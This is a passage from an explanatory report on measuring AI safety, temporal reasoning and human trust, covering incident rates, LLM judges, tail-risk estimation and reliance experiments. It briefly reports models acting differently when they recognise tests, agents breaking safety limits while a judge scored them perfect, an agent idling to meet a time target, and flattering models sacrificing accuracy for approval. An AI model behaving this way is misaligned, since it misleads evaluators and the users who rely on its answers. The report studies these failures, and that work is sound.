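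*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) analysed 479 disengagements from self-driving car tests that four companies ran on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement occurs when a car leaves autonomous mode. The companies ranked differently by total disengagements than by disengagements per mile. Even the rate per mile is closer to a hazard rate than an incident rate, because a disengagement isn't a crash.

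Public incident databases usually have no denominator at all. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, for example, collects incidents from public sources, according to *Name it to tame it*. The total in such a database is

reported incidents = uses × true rate × share of incidents reported

and nobody knows any of the three quantities on the right. If the total doubles in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, but people may also have used it more or journalists may have paid it more attention. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports to classify causes and do not calculate rates from them.

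An incident database can prove that a kind of harm happens, even if no test has provoked it. A test has a known denominator, but its tasks may not resemble real use. Models may also behave differently when they recognise they are being tested.

### How many tasks does a safety test need?

Suppose a system gets through n tasks without an incident. If its true rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit of a 95% confidence bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

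(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 500 clean tasks, the true rate could still be about 6 per 1,000, which is six times B's rate. Showing that a rate is below 1 per 1,000 takes about 3,000 tasks without an incident. The approximation fails for very small samples, but the exact formula still works. After three clean runs, like those in which the cloud agent always looked up the policy, the true violation rate could be as high as 63%.

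Comparing two systems takes many more tasks. The usual formula for the number each system needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For true rates of 1 and 2 per 1,000, the formula gives about 23,500 tasks per system. Telling A from B takes only about 1,400 per system, because the gap between 1 and 8 per 1,000 is much larger.

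If B and C did only 1,000 tasks each, the test would often fail to show that B has the lower incident rate. With true rates of 1 and 2 incidents per 1,000 tasks, C would have fewer incidents than B about 18% of the time, and they would tie about 21% of the time.

This many runs is affordable when tasks are short. Akshathala and colleagues' runs each cost about 6 cents and took about three minutes, so the 47,000 runs needed to compare B and C would cost about $2,900 and take 100 days in sequence, or much less in parallel. A test of this size is rarely practical for tasks that take an agent hours or days.

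The formulas also assume that incidents are independent, but incidents often cluster because one faulty tool or software update can cause many. Pan and colleagues found that Waymo's monthly disengagement counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but after the researchers allowed for the extra variation, they could not distinguish the trend from no change. Doubling the variance also doubles the number of tasks needed for a comparison.

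### What an imperfect judge does to a rare event

Reading 47,000 transcripts by hand is impractical, so evaluators often use a language model as a judge to look for incidents. The judge can make mistakes, as a task grader can, so the reported rate is r = pc + (1 − p)f, where p is the true rate, c is the share of real incidents that the judge catches and f is the share of safe runs that it wrongly flags.

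Suppose the true rate is 1 incident per 1,000 tasks, and a judge catches 90% of incidents but also flags 1% of safe runs. In 1,000 tasks, it flags an average of 0.9 real incidents and about 10 safe runs. It therefore reports about 11 incidents per 1,000 tasks, 11 times the true rate, even though it classifies 99% of runs correctly. Only about 8% of the runs it flags are real incidents.

The false alarms also make systems look more alike. B's reported rate would be 10.9 per 1,000 and C's 11.8, so C would look only 8% more dangerous than B instead of twice as dangerous. Distinguishing the two using only the judge's reports would take about 222,000 tasks per system.

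Solving the equation for p gives a correction:

p = (r − f) / (c − f)

With the numbers above, this is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), which recovers the true rate of 0.001. But the result is very sensitive to f. An evaluator who put f at 0.9% instead of 1% would estimate 2.1 incidents per 1,000 runs, and at 1.1% the estimate would be negative. Measuring f to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 runs known to be safe.

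Having people check every run that the judge flags is usually better. In 10,000 tasks, the judge would flag about 109 runs, of which about 9 would be real incidents. Dividing 9 by c, here 0.9, accounts for the incidents the judge missed. The evaluator still has to estimate c, for instance by planting known incidents among the transcripts, but a small error in c changes the result only slightly.

A language-model judge can also miss failures that fixed checks catch. In a third scenario in the cloud study, several agents had to find out why a payment service had slowed down. A language model that read the logs gave them 100% for completion, safety and reasoning. Akshathala and colleagues' fixed checks of the same logs found that the agents completed the task in only one of three runs (33%), never looked up the policy before acting, and violated the limits meant to protect live systems an average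 of two times per run. Three runs are too few to estimate how often judges fail in this way, but they suggest that evaluators should not rely on a language model to check a rule that a program can check against the logs.

### One catastrophe or many trivial violations

In a single incident rate, a wrong seat booking counts the same as a death. If B's one incident put someone in hospital and C's two incidents each cost a customer $20, most people would consider C safer, even though B has the lower rate.

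Severity weights can correct this. If a minor incident counts as 1 and a serious one as w, B scores w and C scores 2, so B looks safer only if w is less than 2. Almost everyone would choose a larger w, but they would disagree on how large. A system that causes one serious incident is as bad as one that causes 100 minor incidents if w is 100, and far worse if w is 10,000.

Expected loss replaces these weights with an estimate of cost. Like the safety score of Rabanser and colleagues, it multiplies the chance of a violation by the average severity of violations. This works well if the harms can be given a monetary value and their sizes do not vary too much. But Pan and colleagues note that the severity of agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. The average then depends mainly on the catastrophic failures, which the evaluator has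 probably never seen.

For example, suppose 999 incidents in 1,000 cost $100 and the other costs $10 million. The true average is about $10,100. An evaluator who has recorded 100 incidents has a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophe, and would then put the average at $100, about a hundred times too low. An evaluator who has seen one catastrophe would put it at about $100,000, about ten times too high. At B's rate, it takes 100,000 tasks just to collect 100 incidents.

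Recording more incidents does not always improve an estimate of the expected loss. In a Pareto distribution, a common model of heavy-tailed losses, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible loss. If α is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite, and the average of recorded losses does not converge to a finite value.

Limits on the overall rate don't solve the problem either. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI*, put a system in the lowest of five safety bands if at least 20% of its actions are unsafe. That rule would not catch an agent with one catastrophic action in 100. It is more informative to report a separate rate for each level of severity. If the worst level has no recorded incidents, the rule of three shows how high its rate could still be. (Gates on the worst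 level come up in "How should scores be weighted and combined?")

### Estimating behaviour that is too rare to see

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer and it answers a million questions a day, it will give one harmful answer a day on average. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high would take 3 million tests with no harmful answers. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rare behaviour from much smaller samples.

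Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test. For each query they estimate p, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p). In many distributions, the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

log(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b

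Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest-scoring queries and extend it. From a test of 1,000 queries, they can estimate the score that only 1 query in 100,000 should exceed. They use that score as their forecast for the riskiest query in a deployment of 100,000.

The main test of this method used requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, put to several versions of Claude. Forecasts of the risk at 90,000 queries, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, forecasts for the riskiest query came that close 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

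Most of these experiments forecast the chance that a model will produce one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. The method also assumes that people will ask the same kinds of questions after release as in the test, but real attackers change their approach when it fails. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test, while a popular model answers billions of queries.

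Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of answers needed for each query. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version of it, which gives harmful answers much more often, and sample from that version instead. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it:

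estimated risk = (1/k) × the sum over k answers of h(x) × P_original(x) / P_unsafe(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if a judge rates answer x harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an incident. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. It could estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas an ordinary sample of 500 would contain no harmful answers about 95% of the time. But an evaluator needs access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders, and the tests used fairly small models with open weights.

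Angell and colleagues also showed that testing one answer per request can miss many harmful answers. They gave five models 313 harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it had one try at each, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when it had 10,000 tries. With few tries per request, it answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 tries per request it answered more.

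Judge error matters here too. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer among 10,000 safe ones 63% of the time. The judge in this study probably did better, because it flagged Olmo-3-7B at least once on only 17.9% of the requests. If its false-alarm rate was the same for every model, that rate was at most about 1 in 50,000 answers, and most of Llama's 74% would be real.

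Small changes to the wording of a request, made with no attempt to trick the model, could raise or lower the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk in real use, where people phrase the same request in many ways.

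## How is reasoning about time measured?

In the invented table, System A answers 70% of its questions about time correctly, System B 72% and System C 85%. What those percentages mean depends on the questions, because at least five different abilities go by the name of temporal reasoning:

| Ability | Test item | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on dates and durations | A driving licence expires on 18 May 2017, and its owner can renew it up to 117 days early. What is the earliest renewal date? | 21 January 2017 |
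| Ordering events | "Rina went to the interview. She had sold her car the week before." Which event came first? | Selling the car |
| Knowing which facts held when | Who was Chelsea's head coach in March 2022? | Thomas Tuchel |
| Tracking change through a long text | Sixteen quarterly reports each give a new profit margin. What was the margin two quarters before the latest report? | The figure in the fourteenth report |
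| Acting under deadlines | Ask your colleagues who is ordering the cab. If nobody replies within 3 minutes, order one. | A cab ordered promptly once the 3 minutes are up |

The licence question comes from *Test of Time* (Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024), and the cab task is shortened from one in *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026). Researchers also divide the subject in other ways. *TimeBench* (2023) separates symbolic, commonsense and event reasoning into three levels, while many benchmarks distinguish only arithmetic from "semantics", meaning an understanding of relations such as before and during.

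### Tests that keep memorised facts out

A model can sometimes answer a question about time from memory, without reasoning. Fatemi and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Advanced a list of Chelsea's head coaches with their dates in charge, and asked who came before Mauricio Pochettino. It correctly named Frank Lampard, who had returned for a few months in 2023. When they replaced the names with codes but kept the dates, the model picked the wrong coach.

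Test of Time uses made-up facts for its 2,800 questions on the order of events. A program creates a network of entities with names like E69, gives each relation between them a start and an end date, and writes questions about the network. Another 1,850 questions cover arithmetic. A program fills in fresh numbers for these, so memorised answers are of little use.

Scores on made-up facts still depend on how the facts are presented. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 46% of the ordering questions correctly when the facts came in random order, and 74% when the same facts were sorted by entity and date. GPT-4 scored 92% on networks taken from Wikidata, with the names removed, but 40% on networks that linked every entity to every other. The fully linked networks contained about 620 facts on average and the Wikidata networks about 25, so length probably explains much of that gap. *What Really Controls Temporal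 Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) varies presentation in another way, by repeating 750 English questions, a third of them from Test of Time, in other languages, date formats and calendars.

In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro nearly solved some of the question types in Test of Time, scoring 93% on when a relation began or ended and 90% on time zones. These questions can no longer separate strong systems. The model scored only 13.5% on durations, such as one child's age in days when another is 400 days old. That result is too old to be a good guide to current models, many of which can also write a program to do the calculation.

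### Tests that let facts in

Tests that use real text are closer to what people use AI systems for. *TIME* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, has 38,522 questions about wiki data, news and dialogues. But a wrong answer on such a test may come from poor reasoning or a missing fact.

Wang and Dong (2026), in *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, separated the two with 600 puzzles. Each puzzle gives several clues to a date. Some are factual, such as the year of a historical event, and others concern the calendar, such as the day of the week. The model has to list every date that fits. Wang and Dong then rewrote the factual clues to spell out the dates, which left only the reasoning:

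| Model | Correct with facts to recall | Correct with dates spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 15.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 9.3% | 41.8% |

GPT-4.1 was 19 points ahead of GPT-5-nano when both had to recall facts, but less than 3 points ahead when neither did, and with 600 puzzles a gap that small could be due to chance. Most of its lead was in knowledge of history. Web search helped the models with the original puzzles, but they nearly always did even better when the puzzles stated the dates. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well score higher, but an evaluator can make the same comparison with any model.

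### Near answers, formats and consistency

Exact match treats an error of one day and an error of ten years alike. One alternative is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), which comes from forecasting:

sMAPE = (100%/n) × the sum over n questions of |ŷ − y| / (|ŷ| + |y|)

Here y is the correct number and ŷ is the model's answer. The score measures error, so lower is better. If the correct answer is 8 hours, an answer of 9 counts as an error of about 6% and an answer of 24 as an error of 50%.

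*Time to Revisit Exact Match* (Abbood, Meng and Collier, 2025) used exact match and sMAPE to score six open models on 3,434 questions. Llama 3.3 70B came first on exact match, but Qwen2.5-14B came first on sMAPE. Llama sometimes made enormous mistakes, such as answering that a spacecraft took 0.057 days to reach Mars instead of 418. On questions about Wikipedia tables, 49% of all errors were off by exactly one. The right tolerance for such errors depends on the question. Some of those answers are defensible, because someone born in 1950 could be 49 or 50 in 2000. But an answer of 20 January to the licence question would send the owner to the office before renewals open.

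Abbood and colleagues also tried dividing each error by the typical spread of the correct answers, which moved Llama 3.1 8B from last place to second. That ranking looks fragile because a few huge errors could decide it. For overestimates on the Wikipedia questions, the scaled error averaged 48 with a standard deviation of 335.

Partial credit made much less difference on the date puzzles, because models usually found all the dates or none. It raised GPT-5's score from 55.3% to 59.5%.

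Dates in an answer can also cause scoring errors. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a test of 60 answerable questions about figures that the source documents restate sixteen times. Some answers contained the right figures but scored between 0.38 and 0.59, below the pass mark of 0.60, because the scorer penalised them for the dates they mentioned. One whole category appeared to score zero. Three of the four changes the developers made repaired the evaluation rather than the system.

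The answer format matters most when a model has to give a large answer. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) asked five models how every event in a story relates in time to every other. They wrote 360 stories with 101,880 pairs of events and used the 13 relations that James Allen defined in 1983, such as before, meets, overlaps and during. The best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, got 45% of the pairs right, less than the 61% it would have got by always answering "before". On macro-F1, which gives each relation equal weight however rare it is, DeepSeek scored 0.27, while always answering "before" would score 0.06.

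Much of DeepSeek's low accuracy came from formatting errors. It had to fill in a large grid, and one symbol too many or too few disqualified a whole row. When Sakhawat and colleagues recovered the readable parts of those rows, its accuracy rose to about that of the constant answer. DeepSeek correctly answered 75% of the pairs in correctly formatted rows, though a disproportionate share of those pairs came from short stories. In these rows, it struggled mainly with overlapping events, which it hardly ever identified, and with flashbacks. Its accuracy on before-and-after pairs fell from above 90% to 74% when both the story and the list of events put the later event first.

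Consistency can be checked without an answer key, because a model that puts event X before event Y should also put Y after X. DeepSeek broke this rule in 0.3% of pairs and Qwen3.7-Flash in 37.6%. But DeepSeek was wrong on a quarter of the pairs it answered, and forcing its answers to be fully consistent changed its accuracy on them by less than 0.1 points. A system that assumes events happened in the order listed would never contradict itself, and it would be right on 61% of these pairs. Consistency is therefore weak evidence that answers are right, although a contradiction does prove that at least one is wrong. The answer key also contains contradictory relations in 32 of the 360 stories.

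### Agents that must act in time

A system can answer questions about deadlines well and still miss them. In Gaia2, which has 1,120 tasks on a simulated smartphone, the clock keeps running while the model thinks. A checker compares each action that changes something with the correct one, and time-sensitive actions must fall within a set window. These are some of the pass@1 results, in per cent:

| Model | Carrying out instructions | Search | Time | Average of all seven categories |
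|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 31.9 | 26.2 | 5.2 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 64.2 | 2.3 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.8 | 8.1 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 7.3 | 25.8 |

More reasoning improved GPT-5's scores on everything in this table except Time, where it was too slow. When Froger and colleagues removed the delay caused by thinking, GPT-5 (high) rose from 0% to 34.4% on Time and Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 was therefore better than Claude at working out what to do and when, but its slowness gave it the lower Time score. Replacing its 0% with 34.4% would raise its average only from 42 to 47. These results are old, and in June 2026 the newest entries on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* still dated from September 2025.

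*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer models on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. It measures how well agents manage their own working time, whereas METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks. The agents had to work for a requested time, forecast how long a task would take them, and estimate afterwards how long it had taken. The table gives the typical factor by which each agent was off. For example, an agent that works for 5 or 20 minutes when asked to work for 10 is off by a factor of 2.

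| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working for a requested time | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Forecasting its own run time | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Estimating it afterwards, without timestamps or other cues | About 2.6 | 5.4 | About 2.6 |

Fable was the best forecaster but the worst at keeping to a requested time. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, it worked only 1.9 times as long, because it mostly stopped when it considered the task done. That may reflect what it considers a sensible response more than an inability to tell the time. Astra's accuracy also needs qualifying, because in 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish and then sleep until the time was up. The last row covers only 23 tasks, so it is the least certain.

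Agents may also lose track of time because they aren't told how much has passed. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), two agents negotiated a job offer. They nearly always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns. When the limit was four to six minutes, they often did much better if they could see the time remaining. Showing agents the time is not always enough, though. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested whether agents look information up again once it is old, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko report that agents kept failing this test even with timestamps.

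### Does temporal reasoning deserve its own line?

A separate score in an evaluation is useful if the other scores don't already predict it, and easy to interpret if the skills it measures are correlated. A score for acting under deadlines meets the first condition, at least in Gaia2, where GPT-5 (high) led four of the other six categories but scored zero on Time.

There is less support for treating all temporal skills as one ability. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on either the arithmetic or the semantic questions from one of two benchmarks. The models' scores rose by 7 to 23 points on new questions of the same kind from that benchmark, but changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points on questions of the same kind from the other. Training on hard mathematical and logical problems unrelated to time improved those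 skills but left temporal accuracy unchanged. Training on temporal questions mostly improved results on items that demanded knowledge, even when the researchers chose training questions that emphasised calculation or logic.

This is better evidence that the benchmarks' labels are inaccurate than that there is no shared ability. For example, 679 questions in Test of Time's semantic half demanded substantial quantitative reasoning, compared with 41 in its arithmetic half. Small models may also learn a benchmark's answer format faster than they learn to reason. The one large transfer between arithmetic and semantics, a gain of 11 points within a single benchmark, came mostly from better formatting. All six models had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and a trial with a larger model found small, mixed effects. Correlations across many models would test for a shared ability more directly (see "Do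 different metrics measure different things?").

For an agent that has to meet deadlines, a separate score for acting in time is well worth having, ideally both with and without the delay from thinking. The other skills are better reported one by one, with facts supplied in one version of the test and left to memory in another. Suppose the temporal scores of the three invented systems break down like this:

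| Ability (invented data) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date arithmetic | 95% | 70% | 98% |
| Ordering events | 80% | 72% | 95% |
| Knowing which facts held when | 90% | 70% | 97% |
| Tracking change | 75% | 73% | 95% |
| Acting under deadlines | 10% | 75% | 40% |
| Average | 70% | 72% | 85% |

C has the highest average and leads on four of the five abilities, but it fails 60% of the tasks with deadlines, while B fails 25%. A and B have almost the same average, but A is much better at date arithmetic and would be nearly useless for ordering the cab.

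## How is human trust measured, and is more of it better?

In the invented table, users gave System A a mean trust rating of 5.6 out of 7, System B 5.0 and System C 4.4. System A also causes the most incidents. Whether its high rating is a strength depends on whether it deserves that trust and how users act on it.

Trust is an attitude. Most researchers use a definition that John Lee and Katrina See wrote for automation in 2004. Roughly, a person trusts an agent if they expect it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as taking a system's advice. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes it as consistently safe, fair and predictable behaviour.

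People can rely on something they don't trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of AI's hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily.

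Some published "trust" scores measure only how trustworthy a system is. The review by Raza, Sapkota and colleagues proposes one metric for how well AI agents work together and another for how well they use tools, and neither requires any users. AgentAudit's Composite Trust Score also rates the agent (see "How should scores be weighted and combined?").

### Questionnaires

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that about 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. The most popular is a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 to measure trust in automation. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven of the statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between the two sets of ratings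 and concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension. Many researchers therefore reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12.

Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on 1,485 people in the US. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, with one system working well and the other failing. The failing chatbot said that the sky was brown, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. A model with a single dimension fitted the ratings poorly, scoring 0.89 on an index where 0.95 counts as good. A model with separate dimensions for trust and distrust scored 0.95, but it still missed the usual standard on another index. Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, well short of the −1 expected if they were perfect opposites.

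A single average can therefore hide mixed feelings. Someone who rates all 12 statements 6 both trusts and distrusts the system a lot, but averages 4.3 after the distrust ratings are reversed. That is close to the 4.0 of someone who has no strong feelings and rates every statement 4.

Researchers also often reword the statements, such as by replacing "the system" with "the AI", and rarely check that the new version still measures trust. The scale does detect obvious failures, since whether the AI worked well accounted for about 45% of the variation in trust scores, but few real errors are that obvious.

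High trust ratings also don't guarantee that people will follow an AI's advice. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire had a correlation of 0.43 with how often people followed an AI's recommendation, so the scores explained only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

### Taking advice and casting votes

Researchers can instead watch what people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and describes two common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions in which a person's final answer matches the AI's, and the switch fraction is the share in which the person changes their answer after seeing the advice. The agreement fraction includes cases where the person already had the same answer, so it can be high even if nobody uses the advice.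 Neither measure depends on whether the advice was right. The participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were novices, so the results may not apply to experts such as doctors using a diagnostic system.

Records of real conversations avoid the artificial setting of an experiment, but as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they mostly don't reveal what users privately believed or later decided.

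Preference votes are another option. In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants described a personal problem, talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. Votes are cheap to collect, but a vote may reflect trust, tone, speed or length, and the voter often can't check the answers. It also doesn't show how strong the preference was. (Developers can game public leaderboards built on such votes, as "Do composite scores predict performance outside the tests?" explains.)

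### Appropriate reliance

To find out whether people rely on a system at the right times, an experimenter has to know what they would have answered without it. Schemmer and colleagues ask people to answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. They calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where the person was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept / cases where the person was right and the advice wrong

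Both rates leave out cases where the person and the system agreed from the start.

Suppose the users of A and B each disagree with their system on 80 decisions. The system is right and the person wrong in 60 of them, and the reverse is true in the other 20.

| Invented data | Users of A | Users of B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice (of 60) | 57 (95%) | 48 (80%) |
| Followed wrong advice (of 20) | 19 (95%) | 8 (40%) |
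| Relative AI reliance | 95% | 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | 5% | 60% |
| Net gain in correct decisions | 57 − 19 = 38 | 48 − 8 = 40 |

A's users trust their system more and take its advice more often, but they gain less from it. The switch fraction would put A first, because its users changed their answers 76 times and B's only 56 times. (In a real experiment, a difference of 2 decisions in 80 could easily be due to chance.)

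B's advantage depends on how often the systems are wrong. If they were right in 70 of the 80 disagreements, and people followed good and bad advice at the same rates as before, A's users would gain 57 correct decisions and B's 52. With a very accurate system, sceptical users may lose more by rejecting good advice than they gain by spotting the few errors.

B's users also did no better than if they had followed the system every time, which would have gained them 60 − 20 = 40. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the system together outperform each of them alone, so B's users just miss that standard. Someone who always knew which answer was right would gain 60, but people can't be expected to do that if nothing distinguishes good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes the fairer approach of comparing people's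 results with the best anyone could achieve by combining the information in the person's own prediction and the AI's recommendation.

Schemmer and colleagues measured the two rates in 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the participants saw only the AI's verdict. The others also saw which words had influenced it, and their relative AI reliance was higher, at 38.9% against 29.6%. Relative self-reliance was about the same in both groups (69.5% and 71.9%). Trust was also about the same, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the change in behaviour.

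People who saw only the AI's verdict followed correct advice 29.6% of the time and wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they hardly distinguished between the two. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these people mostly ignored the AI. That wasn't unreasonable, because the researchers had picked the reviews so that the AI's verdict was wrong on half of them. The rate of following correct advice has to be read together with the rate of rejecting wrong advice. If people follow advice equally often whether it is right or wrong, the two rates add up to 100%, as they do for A's users. For B's users they add up to 140%.

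Explanations often fail to help people tell good advice from bad. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tested three other remedies in an experiment with 400 people, including a permanent warning and highlighting of uncertain words. All three reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some cases, but mostly did not improve appropriate reliance.

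Both rates can be measured only when people have first formed their own answer. Someone who asks an agent to book a trip has usually not planned the same trip first, so an evaluator would have to measure something else, such as how often the person checks the booking and catches a mistake.

### Do people notice that an assistant is usually wrong?

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people adjust their reliance on AI as they gain experience. Psychology students answered 30 tricky two-option questions on science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of them with an AI adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer, using false statements if necessary. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with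 the student.

In the first experiment, 123 students talked with GPT-4.5 and were told the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of students, and the one that had always been wrong still persuaded 61%. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because students had felt unsure about the last question. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the two advisers persuaded 90% and 89%, respectively.

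The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback, and used a fifth question that each student had answered correctly and with great confidence. The adviser therefore had to argue for the wrong answer. These are the shares of students who gave up their correct answer after a conversation:

| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
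| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance. With feedback, students learned to resist the bad adviser, but the good adviser's record also made them more likely to follow its first error. Relative self-reliance on that question was 33%, compared with 79% for students whose adviser had always been wrong.

A questionnaire alone would have made the students look more cautious than they were. In a survey at the end of the first experiment, which gave feedback, they rated the adviser that had been wrong four times only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, although it had persuaded most of them in the last conversation. Students in the second experiment, who got no feedback, reported that the always-right adviser made fewer errors, but they followed both advisers equally often.

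These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the adviser was trying to persuade and most of the questions were hard for the students. But ordinary users often get no feedback either. Someone who asks for career advice may not see the result for years, and even then may not know whether the advice caused it.

### Flattery and confident answers

If people trust an assistant partly because it agrees with them, a developer can raise its trust rating without making it more reliable. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement, and two were told to be mildly or strongly flattering. Each version was tested on general knowledge, then on questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong or different answer. In a separate study, 200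 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions.

| Version | General knowledge | Accuracy under pressure | Mean trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% | 4.26 |
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | 3.73 |

After adjustment, the difference in trust was 0.52 points (95% interval 0.25 to 0.78). People also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The strongly flattering version got 8.7% of the questions right under pressure, but its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the version with no special instructions, which already agreed with users a great deal.

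This doesn't prove that people prefer wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and trust on different tasks, and the accuracy-first version may have scored lower because of its tone. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on their emails, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied advice on personal conflicts in two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. Those whose AI took their side trusted it 8% to 9% more, depending on the kind of trust, and were 13% more willing to use it again. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The published version (2026) reports three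 experiments with 2,405 people.

In the live experiment, however, Cheng and colleagues compared the flattering AI with one told to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The results therefore show the difference between approval and disapproval, and flattery would probably have a smaller effect when compared with a balanced answer.

People may not recognise flattery even when it harms their work. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) asked novices to fix faulty machine-learning programs with an AI's help. Those with a highly flattering assistant relied on it too much and did badly, and most users said they had not noticed the flattery.

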